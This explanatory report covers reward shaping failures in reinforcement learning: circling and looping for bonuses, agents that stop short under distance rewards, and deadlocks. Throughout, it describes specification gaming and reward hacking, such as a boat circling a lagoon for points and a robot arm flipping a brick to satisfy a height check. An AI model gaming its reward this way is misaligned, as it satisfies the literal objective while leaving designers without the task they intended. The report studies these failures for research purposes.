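# Reward shaping failures in reinforcement learning: deadlock and greedy convergence

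## Sparse rewards, shaping rewards and what can go wrong

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives numerical rewards, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more of them. Reward shaping adds extra rewards to the task to give the program some guidance before it first succeeds. This often helps, but it can also go badly wrong. A program that earns a bonus for moving towards a goal may circle instead of arriving, or stop permanently near the goal. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, it may make a push that earns a quick reward but leaves the puzzle unsolvable.

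### The vocabulary, in a small maze

A maze of eleven open cells is enough to introduce the standard terms. S is the start, G the goal, and # a wall.

```
S . . .
# # # .
. . . .
. # # #
G # # #
```

The program that learns is the agent, and everything outside it that responds to its choices is the environment. At each step the agent is in some state, here the cell it occupies, and picks an action, here a move up, down, left or right. A move into a wall or off the edge leaves it where it was. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. In this maze the agent's position is enough, but if there were a locked door, the state would also have to record whether the agent holds the key. Researchers call a task of this form a Markov decision process.

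A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either one action or a probability for each action. An episode is one run through the task. The task's rules end the episode when the agent reaches a terminal state, such as G. A time limit may also end it while the agent is still in the corridor.

The task reward is the reward that defines success, before anyone adds anything to it. Let it be 1 for the move into G and 0 for every other move. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Counting from time t, the return is

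Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁  (k = 0, 1, 2, …)

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ once more. The shortest route from S to G takes ten moves, so with γ = 0.9 an agent that makes no mistakes has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. An agent that wastes four moves on the way gets 0.9¹³, about 0.25. Discounting therefore favours the quick route although the task reward makes no mention of speed. With γ = 1 the two agents would tie.

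An optimal policy gives the highest expected return, where the expectation is needed because many environments and policies involve chance. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. Under the optimal policy in this maze, a cell k moves from the goal has the value γᵏ⁻¹, so values rise steadily along the corridor towards G. An agent that knew these values could solve the maze by always stepping to the neighbouring cell with the highest value, but it has to discover them first.

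### Why a sparse reward is hard to learn from

The reward in the maze is sparse because the agent receives it only on reaching the goal. At the start of training, the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another, so it picks at random. If the route takes ten moves and the time limit is also ten, the agent succeeds only if every move is correct. Each move has a one in four chance of being correct, so the probability of success is 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in a million episodes. After a million episodes, there is still a 39% chance that the agent has never reached the goal. If the route and time limit were twice as long, the chance of success in each episode would be about one in a million million.

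Until the first success, the agent learns nothing useful. Many methods keep an estimate of the return for each action in each state, often starting from zero. After every move, they shift the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. While all the rewards and estimates are zero, these updates change nothing. Reaching G for the first time is therefore the slowest part of learning. That first arrival raises the estimate for the last move of the route, and later visits raise the estimates for earlier moves, one after another, back to the start.

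The chance of success depends on what a wrong move does. In this maze it only wastes time, and without the ten-move limit a random agent would reach G after 220 moves on average, which is manageable. The one-in-a-million figure applies where the limit is tight or where a wrong move ruins the attempt, as when a bicycle falls over. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in language models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning. The reward typically depends only on the final answer, an early mistake can invalidate everything after it, and the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the number of steps.

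### Adding a reward, and choosing a proxy

A shaping reward is an extra reward that the designer adds during training to guide the agent. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) writes the combined reward as R′ = R + F, where R is the task reward and F is the shaping reward, which can depend on the state, the action and the next state. The agent trains on R′, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) stresses that the agent's performance must still be measured by R alone. A high score on R′ does not by itself show that the agent does the task well, because F is there only to help it learn.

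Shaping can make learning much faster. Suppose F gives the maze agent 0.1 for every move that shortens its remaining route, so each correct move brings immediate feedback. A random agent needs four tries on average to find the right move in any one cell, so it needs roughly forty tries for ten cells instead of the million episodes. The number of tries grows in proportion to the length of the route rather than exponentially.

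Computing this bonus requires already knowing the route, and designers who knew the route would seldom need the agent. They usually have a proxy instead, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they want. The most common proxy is distance to the goal, but straight-line distance is a poor one in this maze because G lies four cells directly below S, behind a wall. The first three moves of the correct route each take the agent farther from G, and the agent is not nearer to G than it was at the start until after the fifth move. Similarly, a chess program that earns points for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game.

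Every extra term in the reward carries some risk of this sort. Yang and colleagues describe shaping and reward exploitation as coupled, because each added component gives the policy something new to exploit. Sparse rewards contain very little, so they are harder both to exploit and to learn from.

### Where the idea came from

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner used it for rewarding successive approximations to a desired behaviour. He and his colleagues once tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited a long time for a swipe to reward, but none came, which is roughly the random agent's situation in the maze. So they began to reward even the slightest resemblance to a swipe, at first just looking at the ball, and then selected responses that were closer and closer to a swipe. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking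 the ball off the walls of its box.

Bahrpeyma traces the present practice of adding F to R back to Skinner's work on conditioning, by way of the training of physical robots. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then steer it to a goal. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, they described the ideas from behavioural psychology as having only recently entered reinforcement learning. Skinner's team raised the standard as the pigeon improved, so that it no longer got food just for looking at the ball. Shaping in reinforcement learning does not always do this, and a fixed shaping reward keeps rewarding the early approximation throughout training.

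### Three different failures

Reward shaping can fail in at least three ways. In each case the agent collects some reward but does not finish the task, so the failures can look alike even though their causes and fixes differ.

The added reward can change which policy is best. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal without penalising it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. The learning algorithm was not at fault, since circling can bring a higher return than arriving under R + F. A designer could in principle work that out on paper before training. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known faults in shaping to rewards that are not potential-based, meaning they are not computed from the change in a score attached to each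 state.

Training can also settle on a worse policy even when the shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose the maze agent receives, at the end of each episode, a reward equal to minus its straight-line distance from G. Reaching the goal scores 0, the maximum, and staying at S scores −4. Stopping one, two or three cells along the corridor scores less than −4, so an agent that starts down the corridor but doesn't finish does worse than one that never moves. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) notes that any state that maximises a distance reward also achieves the goal, but that such rewards can create local optima. A local optimum is a policy that no small change improves, although a very different policy is better. This report uses "greedy convergence" to mean training that settles on behaviour with quick partial reward and stops finding the full solution.

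The remaining failure, deadlock, depends on the rules of the task. A deadlock is a state from which the agent can no longer solve the task, although play can go on. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and the puzzle is lost if that corner is not a target square. The small maze has no deadlocks because every open cell connects to G.

A random agent will reach deadlocks even under a sparse reward, without any shaping. But shaping can reward a move that causes a deadlock if the move also improves the proxy, so the failures can overlap. An agent may push a box into a corner because the bonus for the push outweighs the reward for solving the puzzle, in which case the bonus has changed which policy is best. Or the solution may be worth far more, but the agent has settled on the push because it has never seen a solution.

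One way to separate these cases is to imagine a perfect learner, which always finds the policy with the highest expected return under its training reward. It would still circle on the bicycle. It would walk the corridor to G in the maze with the distance reward, even though the first four cells on the way score worse than S. It would avoid the corner in Sokoban if the solution was worth more than the push. Real learners fall short of this ideal, and working out how far short is often the hardest part of the diagnosis.

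### Which of these is specification gaming?

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face high off the floor and was easier than lifting the block and placing it on the blue one. Other researchers, including Yang and colleagues, call this sort of behaviour "reward hacking".

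The circling bicycle fits the definition closely. The literal objective was R + F, and the agent scored well on it in a way the designers did not intend. Krakovna and colleagues attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. That seems right for the bicycle, since the algorithm worked correctly.

The agent that never leaves S fails partly because of the designer and partly because of the learning method. It does not satisfy even the literal objective, since it scores −4 on the designer's distance reward when 0 was available. The designer chose a proxy that ignores walls. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly enough to cover auxiliary rewards, so the distance reward could count as a bad specification in their sense. But a learning method that explored more widely could have found the goal under the same reward.

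The distinction matters in practice because the two failures respond differently to a better algorithm. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss, so improving the learner can make gaming worse. In the maze, however, the designer needs a learner that explores better. Training for longer may not be enough, because an agent that has settled at S and rarely tries anything else can spend another million episodes there without reaching the end of the corridor.

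## Bonuses that pay the agent for circling or stopping short

Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles because every lap earned reward. If the goal is far away, a rider on a circle gets closer to it by the circle's diameter in one half of the lap and moves the same distance away in the other. The agent was rewarded for getting closer but not penalized for moving away, so each lap earned reward for 40 to 100 metres of progress even though the bicycle ended where it had started. A bicycle is also very stable on a circle of the right radius. The writer Brian Christian notes in 80,000 Hours' *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* that circling fast was a lot easier to learn than riding in a straight line.

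The other standard example is a simulated soccer player whose designers gave it points for taking possession of the ball. It learned to "vibrate" next to the ball without ever moving it. According to Aibrary's summary of Christian's book, the player earned thousands of points a second this way. That figure is third-hand and may be exaggerated, but the mechanism is clear enough. The player can lose possession and take it again, so its loop is much shorter than the bicycle's.

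### Why every loop pays

Klassen reduces the bicycle problem to four positions in a row with a goal beyond the last one. Each move along the row, forward or back, has a reward of −1. The final step into the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. The direct route from the first position earns 100 − 3 = 97. If the designer adds 3 to the reward for every forward move along the row, the direct route earns 106, but a step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1. Any policy that reaches the goal would then earn 1 more by adding another round trip, so no policy that reaches the goal can be optimal.

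The fault doesn't depend on these numbers. Let Φ be a score for each state, higher for states that look closer to success, and let the bonus be

F = max(0, Φ(next) − Φ(current)).

The agent earns whatever it adds to the score and pays nothing for what it loses. Suppose it goes round a loop on which the score runs 0, 3, 1, 2 and back to 0. The changes are +3, −2, +1 and −2. They add up to zero, as they must on any loop, because the agent ends with the score it began with. The gains alone come to 4, and the agent collects 4. Since gains and losses are equal in size on every loop, the gains are always half of the total movement:

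Σ max(0, ΔΦ) = ½ Σ |ΔΦ|

where ΔΦ is the change in score at each step. The right-hand side is positive unless the score stays constant all the way round. So every loop on which the score varies at all yields a profit, and the next lap yields it again.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, prove this and work out what a loop is worth in a small grid world. Their agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. Its score is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the distance at the start, which is √72 or about 8.5 cells. One step can therefore raise the score by at most 1/8.5 ≈ 0.118. Going back and forth between two neighbouring cells takes six actions: a step, two turns to face the other way, a step back and two more turns. With γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth up to

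0.118 × (1 + 0.99⁶ + 0.99¹² + …) = 0.118 / (1 − 0.99⁶) ≈ 2.0.

Reaching the goal pays 1 minus a small deduction for the time taken, so never more than 1.

Comparing 2.0 with 1 slightly understates the return from reaching the goal, because an agent also collects the distance bonus on its way there. It is fairer to compare the two policies from the last cell before the goal, where both have collected the same bonuses. Stepping into the goal earns at most 1 plus a last bonus of 0.118. Turning round and shuttling back and forth earns about 1.9, and the task's limit of 324 steps reduces that by only a few per cent. A perfect learner would therefore walk up to the goal and then move back and forth in front of it. The learners that Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained were far from perfect, but none of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task either.

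### A bonus for every step in a good place

Christian draws the general lesson from the bicycle that designers should reward states of the environment, not the agent's actions. He gives the example of his collaborator Tom Griffiths, who praised his small daughter for sweeping up some rubbish. She then tipped it back onto the floor so that she could sweep it up again. Christian thinks Griffiths should have praised the clean floor.

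That advice closes the child's loop, but a designer who follows it literally can fall into a related trap. Suppose the agent stands one move from a goal worth G, in a state that earns a bonus b at every step, and that reaching the goal ends the episode. Entering now earns G. Waiting one step and then entering earns b + γG. Waiting is the better choice whenever

b > (1 − γ)G.

The agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it waits again. Never entering is worth b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the threshold is a hundredth of the goal reward, and if the goal is worth 1, a bonus of 0.02 makes waiting forever worth 2. Long tasks are more vulnerable because they need a γ close to 1 for the distant goal to count, and raising γ lowers the threshold. Without discounting, any positive bonus is enough. Under a time limit, the best policy still waits, entering only on the last possible move.

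This mistake is still common in rewards that language models write. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid tasks and audited the results. One of the two main faults they found was "reward flooding", in which shaping reward piles up while the task remains undone. They note that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer episodes and delayed endings. On a task where the agent must get past lava, agents succeeded 64% of the time without shaping and 38% of the time with a reward the model wrote in one attempt. The runs varied by roughly 20 percentage points either way, and the drop alone doesn't show which fault was responsible, but it suggests that a careless shaping reward can be worse than none.

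A robot arm that holds on to a brick instead of stacking it may be a different kind of failure, though it looks similar. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Episodes lasted 150 steps. At each step, the main rewards in the published version were 0.125 for having the fingers around the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for having it stacked. While they were designing these rewards, one agent would not stack the bricks because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began.

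With the published amounts, a perfect learner would let go of the brick. If the gap between the two rewards lasted six steps, the agent would lose 1.5 in reward. Each step with the bricks stacked earns 0.75 more than a step spent holding, so it would recover the loss in two steps. Popov and colleagues don't give the amounts used when the agent refused to stack. If they were similar, the best policy was still to stack, and training had settled on holding the brick because every way to do better began with a loss of reward. That would be greedy convergence, which better exploration could fix. Lowering the grasping reward would help whether or not the amounts were similar.

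### The boat and the brick

Two older cases turn up repeatedly in the literature on specification gaming. In both, the designers can say exactly which term the agent exploited.

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the agent to finish the race quickly, but it earned its reward by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* reports that the agent scored 20 percent higher on average than human players without finishing the race. In OpenAI's account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the boat found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

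The exploited term was the reward for hitting a target, which the agent could earn again each time the target reappeared. Krakovna and colleagues classify it as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy because it was not potential-based. One repair is to score the boat by its progress along the course, rewarding increases and penalizing decreases equally, so that a lap of the lagoon earns roughly nothing. Another is to reward each target only once per race, so that circling the lagoon earns nothing after the first lap. The second repair is easier to write but leaves a smaller fault, since the boat may still go out of its way to hit the three targets before it starts racing. With either repair, the reward for finishing has to exceed whatever reward the boat gives up by crossing the line.

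The flipped Lego brick comes from the same experiments as the arm that would not let go. The arm earned a fixed grasping reward for having the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, which the designers took as proof that the arm was holding it. But the program mistakenly measured the height of the brick's bottom face, so an upturned brick on the table also qualified. Because the reward was fixed, placing the upturned brick on the other one would have been harder than leaving it on the table and would have earned no more grasping reward.

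Measuring the height of the brick's lowest point, whichever face it is on, would fix this term, because turning a brick over on a table does not raise that point. The stacking reward needs more than this, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest requiring the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick. They warn that it is easy to miss one of these conditions.

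Removing the grasping reward was not realistic, because with only the reward for stacking, the agent failed to learn the full task from its ordinary starting positions. With rewards for reaching and grasping as well, it learned to grasp but got no further. It stacked the bricks only after Popov and colleagues added a reward that rose smoothly as the held brick approached the other one. Some agents also learned a grasp unsuitable for stacking. A better reference point wouldn't prevent that, because the bonus is the same for every grasp, while the right grasp depends on what the arm has to do next.

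### Charging for moves away

The obvious patch for the bicycle is to subtract points when the rider moves away from the goal. How many points matters a good deal. Suppose the designer pays a for each unit of score gained and charges c for each unit lost. On any loop the gains and losses are equal, so if each comes to P, the loop earns

aP − cP = (a − c)P.

If the penalty for moving backward is smaller than the bonus for moving forward, the agent still gains by circling, but more slowly. If the two are equal, circling earns no net bonus. In Klassen's row of positions, subtracting 3 from the reward for every backward move makes a step forward and a step back total −2, the same as before shaping. The agent then earns the same 9 extra points on every route from the first position to the goal, so the extra points no longer favour one route over another.

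If a designer sets the penalty for retreating higher than the reward for approaching, to be safe, the agent is punished for any route that has to move away from the goal before reaching it. In the maze from the previous section, the correct route first takes the agent one cell farther from the goal in straight-line distance, then five cells nearer. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each cell it approaches, loses 10 for each cell it retreats, and earns 1 for reaching the goal. The whole route earns 5 − 10 + 1 = −4 before discounting, while staying at the start earns 0, so the best policy is never to move. The standard Sokoban reward uses a penalty that matches the reward, giving −1 for removing a box from a target.

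Discounting leaves the agent a small net gain from circling even when the penalty for stepping back equals the bonus for stepping forward. In the grid world, the agent gains 0.118 on its step towards the goal and loses 0.118 on its step back, but the loss comes three actions later and so is multiplied by 0.99³. The agent therefore gains about 0.0035 per lap, or 0.06 in total if it circles forever. This is far less than 2.0 and would rarely matter beside a goal worth 1. Potential-based shaping removes this gain too, by multiplying the next state's score by γ.

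Subtracting reward when an agent undoes its progress cannot fix a score that measures the wrong thing. If a robot arm were rewarded according to changes in the height of a brick's bottom face, it would gain reward by flipping the brick and keep it as long as it left the brick upside down.

### Paying each milestone once

The other common fix is to reward an achievement only the first time. *Learning to Play Soccer From Scratch* (2021) combines this with penalties in its hand-crafted reward. A player earns reward for approaching the ball until it first comes within kicking distance, when it gets one large bonus. It cannot collect this bonus again by vibrating next to the ball. After the bonus, it earns reward for kicks and dribbles that bring the ball closer to the opponents' goal, and loses reward for moving far from the ball or letting the ball get close to its own goal. Whether a slower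 loop with the ball would still earn net reward depends on how the rewards compare with the penalties, as it did for the bicycle.

To give a bonus only once, the reward function also has to record that it has already given it. The reward for reaching the ball then depends on the player's history as well as its position. If the agent has no access to that record, the same action in the same place will sometimes earn a bonus and sometimes not, for no reason the agent can detect. Wang and colleagues give each reward function a memory that lasts for one episode, partly to handle one-time bonuses.

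They also caution that a one-time bonus can still change which route the agent prefers. Their example of a typical bonus is 0.2 for picking up a key. If the door is already open, the key is useless, but the agent may still fetch it for the bonus. When the goal is ten moves away and worth 1, and γ = 0.99, the direct route earns 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. A thirty-move detour that picks up the key on the tenth move earns 0.2 × 0.99⁹ + 0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.930, so the best policy takes the detour. The agent still reaches the goal, so this fault is much milder than endless circling, and with a bonus of 0.1 the direct route is better again. A designer can therefore keep one-time bonuses fairly safe by making them small compared with the discounted reward lost by a detour, though a bonus that small gives the learner a weaker signal.

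A reward from city navigation shows how the patches work together. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained agents to travel through London, Paris and New York using photographs from Google Street View. The agent moves between panoramas about ten metres apart, reaches a goal by coming within 100 metres of it, and then receives a new goal. From 200 metres away it can also earn early rewards:

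early reward = max(0, min(1, (200 − d)/100)) × goal reward

where d is the distance to the goal in metres. At 150 metres this is half the goal reward, and at 110 metres nine tenths of it. With no further conditions, an agent could stand 110 metres from the goal and collect almost a full goal reward at every step. To stop it from harvesting early rewards around the goal, Mirowski and colleagues pay only once per panorama, and only when the distance is decreasing.

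Both conditions are necessary. If the agent only had to get closer to the goal, it could move back and forth between panoramas 120 and 110 metres away and earn nine tenths of a goal reward on every approach. This is the same loop as the bicycle's, but with a much higher rate of reward. If the only rule was that each panorama could give a reward once, the agent could tour every street in the ring around the goal and collect from every panorama, whether or not it was getting closer. Together, the conditions cap the total reward and prevent the agent from earning it by moving sideways or away from the goal.

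They still allow some routes to earn more than others. An agent that walks straight in, past panoramas at 190, 180 and so on down to 110 metres, collects 4.5 goal rewards before it arrives. If "decreasing" means closer than one step ago, an agent could also earn more by backing out along one street and returning by another, where it has not yet collected the rewards. The main deterrent is time, since an episode lasts 1,000 steps and every detour delays the next goal. The trained agents do not seem to have spent much time on detours, as the number of steps they needed grew in proportion to the straight-line distance to the goal. Mirowski and colleagues also reported only goal rewards, so extra early rewards could not have inflated the results.

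They still kept the shaped zone small. Their agent receives its previous reward as an input, so in a larger zone it might have learned to follow the rising rewards to the goal instead of learning to read the goal's description. To teach longer journeys, they started with goals within 500 metres and gradually moved them farther away.

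## Distance rewards and the pull of the nearest wrong answer

An agent can stop short of the goal even when reaching it would bring the highest return. This greedy convergence often happens when the shaping reward is minus the distance to the goal, one of the simplest choices. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still presents this reward as a standard alternative to a sparse one.

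In *Keeping Your Distance*, Alexander Trott and colleagues at Salesforce Research write the reward for an episode that ends in state s as

r(s) = 1 if d(s, g) ≤ δ, and −d(s, g) otherwise

where g is the goal, d is a distance and δ is how close counts as arriving. The agent receives this once, at the end of the episode, so it can't profit from going round in loops. Arriving scores 1 and every other ending scores below zero, so the best policy is the right one wherever the walls are.

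Walls affect whether an agent can reach the goal through small improvements. On an open plane, it usually can, by ending a little nearer each time. But if the goal is behind a wall, the spot on the near side may score better than everything around it, which makes stopping there a local optimum.

### How training settles on the wrong spot

In the small maze from the first section, for example, G is four cells below S, behind a wall. With a time limit of ten moves, just enough to reach G, an agent that moves at random ends its episodes as follows:

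| Where the episode ends | Share of episodes | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| At S | 34% | −4 |
| 1 cell along the route | 28% | −4.12 |
| 2 cells along | 19% | −4.47 |
| 3 cells along, at the first corner | 11% | −5 |
| 4 cells along | 5% | −4.24 |
| 5 to 9 cells along | 2.7% | −3.61 to −1 |
| At G | 0.0001% | 1 |

Many common algorithms run a batch of episodes, then make the actions in the better episodes more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. They judge each episode against others from the same policy, which may all be failures. In a simple model from Trott and colleagues, training acts roughly as if an episode had earned 2q − 1, where q is the probability that it ends nearer to the goal than another episode drawn from the same policy. This value is positive if the episode ends nearer to the goal than more than half of the others.

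In the maze, an episode that ends at S beats 64% of the others, ties with 34% and loses to fewer than 3%. An episode that ends at the first corner beats none and loses to 89%. Every route to G passes through that corner, but it is the worst place to finish, so training discourages the moves that lead there.

The next batch contains more endings at S and fewer beyond the corner. This loss of variety makes success much less likely, because the agent needs ten correct moves in a row. If the probability of each correct move falls from 1/4 to 1/8, the chance of a perfect run falls from about one in a million to one in a billion. Meanwhile the average reward rises from −4.23 towards −4, so the training curve shows progress. Eventually almost every episode ends at S with the same score, leaving the agent almost no better episodes to learn from.

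The agent can still find the whole route if it learns to continue past the corner before it stops going there. It can learn this from the few episodes that get past the corner, because each further step raises the score. In the small maze, 19% of random episodes end at the corner or beyond, so a real learner has a fair chance. A longer detour makes success much less likely, because a random walker needs about four times as many moves to get twice as far.

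Trott and colleagues illustrate the trap with an agent that moves along a warped circular track. An episode lasts five steps, and the reward depends only on the final position. At one point the track comes close to the goal without reaching it, and the agent has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. During training, the agent's final positions cluster at that point.

They then changed the reward for episodes that end away from the goal to

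min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, trap))

so that distance from the trap made up for distance from the goal. The agent quickly learned to reach the goal, still within five steps. The goal had therefore been within its range all along, and the shape of the reward around the trap had kept it away. Designers seldom know in advance where the trap is, so the team's remedy, Sibling Rivalry, estimates its position during training.

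### Telling the causes apart

An agent that gets stuck near the goal may have explored too little, or discounting may have made late success worth too little. The agent may also have to accept a lower proxy reward before it can reach the goal. These causes often occur together, but they need different fixes.

Discounting is the easiest to check, because a designer can work out its effect on paper. It plays no part in the curved track, where the reward comes once and γ = 1. It matters when the agent receives minus the distance at every step. Suppose the agent stands 3 units from the goal behind a wall, and the way round takes 80 steps at an average distance of 10. Staying forever costs 3/(1 − γ), while going round costs about 10(1 − γ⁸⁰)/(1 − γ). Going round is cheaper only if

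γ⁸⁰ > 0.7, or γ > 0.9956.

With the common choice of γ = 0.99, the best policy is to stay by the wall, so better exploration would not help. A bonus for arriving would have to be about 560 to make going round the better policy. Even without discounting, a time limit can make staying the best policy. Going round incurs a total penalty of 800, so staying is better if the episode lasts fewer than 267 steps. In these cases the reward has changed which policy is best, so the failure is not greedy convergence.

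In some tasks, the geometry forces an agent to move away from its target before it can reach it, so a distance-based reward must get worse before it improves. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) give the example of a robot arm that must slide a ring down over a 15-centimetre peg. If the reward is based on the distance between the ring and the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down beside the peg, because placing it over the peg would require first lifting it above the top, away from the target. Robots that steer with both axles have a similar problem when they line up with a parking position. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) avoids a straight-line distance reward because such a reward penalises manoeuvres that the robot often needs.

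Poor exploration can cause the failure even when no step on the right route takes the agent further from the goal. In another task from *Keeping Your Distance*, the agent moves over a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all switched off, and has to reproduce a target pattern. The distance is the number of wrong pixels, so every correct switch reduces it. But most pixels should stay off, so if the pattern has 20 pixels on, 88% of random switches on the blank grid increase the distance. The agent soon learned not to switch any pixels and never made progress. In a similar building task in the game Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks after only about 1,000 episodes.

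The deep Q-network (DQN), which kept trying random actions, gradually solved the pixel task, which fits the exploration account. But it did so only when it received the distance reward at every step, never when the reward came at the end. The timing of the reward therefore mattered as well as the amount of exploration.

### Deceptive mazes and other tests

Most of the direct tests of plain distance rewards are now history. Researchers ran them between 2011 and 2020, on small simulated tasks.

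The oldest of these comes from evolutionary computation, where a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, copies the best ones and randomly changes the copies. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a robot through a maze, scoring each network by how close the robot finished to the exit. For comparison, they ran evolution with random scores and with "novelty search", which rewards a robot for finishing where no earlier robot has finished. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

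| Maze | Distance score | Random score | Novelty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | not run | 5 of 100 |

Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive when following the score is unlikely to reach the objective in a reasonable time. An everyday example they give is the woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens when you push them together. Both mazes had dead ends near the exit. The distance score still worked much better than a random score in the medium maze, but it didn't help at all in the hard one. The last row is a reason not to conclude that ignoring the goal is generally better. With the outer walls open, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering off in a different direction.

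The mechanism resembles that of the small maze, with a population in place of a batch of episodes. Researchers still use this maze to test new methods. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023), for example, used a version of it to argue that splitting up the objective can overcome deception without explicitly rewarding variety.

Trott and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in a 10-by-10 maze with exactly one path between any two squares. The agent knew its own coordinates and those of the goal but could not see the walls. With the distance reward, PPO never reached the goal in five runs. It consistently learned to go to a corridor at the top of the maze and stay there.

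Discounting cannot explain this, because γ was 1. PPO also received a bonus for keeping its choices varied, but this did not prevent the failure. However, the maze was hard to explore under any reward. Hindsight experience replay, which learns from a failed episode by treating the place it reached as the goal, succeeded in only one of five runs with a sparse reward. The distance reward also failed at the wall in a U-shaped maze with a simulated four-legged robot. There, hindsight replay found the goal in three of five runs, and a curiosity bonus with a sparse reward found it in two. These are small samples, and both methods had help that plain PPO lacked, but the distance reward seems to have been worse than no distance information.

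The robot-arm evidence is more mixed than the ring example suggests. Florensa and colleagues added a distance penalty to a method that starts the arm near the goal and gradually moves the starting positions outwards. The penalty made little difference on the ring task, but it made learning considerably worse on a task where the arm had to insert a key, turn it 90 degrees, push it forward and turn it back. The ring task was probably less affected because the arm had already practised from positions with the ring on the peg, so it was less likely to settle with the ring beside the peg. A distance term can therefore be fairly harmless if the agent already knows the last part of the route.

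In *Reinforcement Learning with Goal-Distance Gradient*, Jiang and Qin (2020) deliberately included a decoy, a region close to the goal in a straight line and at most 10 steps from the start. The goal itself was more than 80 steps from the start, around an obstacle. An agent with a distance reward went to the decoy and never left. An agent with the same learning algorithm but a sparse reward avoided this trap and kept exploring, but it did not reach the goal either. The methods that succeeded learned the number of steps between two states and used it instead of straight-line distance.

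Agents trained with a distance reward can fail in ways other than greedy convergence, which should at least leave them nearer the target than they began. In *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017) trained an agent to move blocks on a board according to written instructions. When its only reward was minus the distance to the target, the agent finished 8.36 block widths away on average. An agent that stopped immediately would have finished 5.95 away, and the paper's full method finished 3.60 away.

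The training method is a better explanation. It used only the immediate reward, which was minus the distance and therefore negative for nearly every move, good or bad. Each update therefore made the chosen action less likely, even if that action had moved the block closer. The full method instead used the reduction in distance, which is positive when the block moves closer and negative when it moves away. Removing that term raised the error from 3.60 to 4.33, so distance was useful in this form.

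Recent work has not fully separated the effect of the distance measure from the effect of how the agent receives it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that Trott's team gave the reward mainly at the end of the episode, so either the distance measure or the timing could have caused the failure. In their own experiments in November 2026, they gave a potential-based distance signal at every step to an agent that had to cross a line of lava. The agent learned no faster with straight-line distance than with the sparse reward. They also cite a 2026 study in which drones flying at 9 metres per second succeeded 0% of the time with straight-line distance and 43.75% of the time with a distance that accounts for obstacles.

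### When random play already points the right way

Greedy learning often works well, and a study of 155 standard test environments suggests when to expect this. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) mapped every state of these environments, which include Atari games and small grid worlds. For each action, they calculated the expected return from taking it and then playing at random for the rest of the episode. In about two thirds of the environments, always choosing the action with the highest such return would be optimal.

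PPO succeeded more often in environments with this property, finding an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of 104, compared with 15 of the 51 environments without it. A follow-up paper, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), added a 25% chance that an action would repeat. In more than half of these noisier versions, the greedy rule still got at least 95% of the best possible return.

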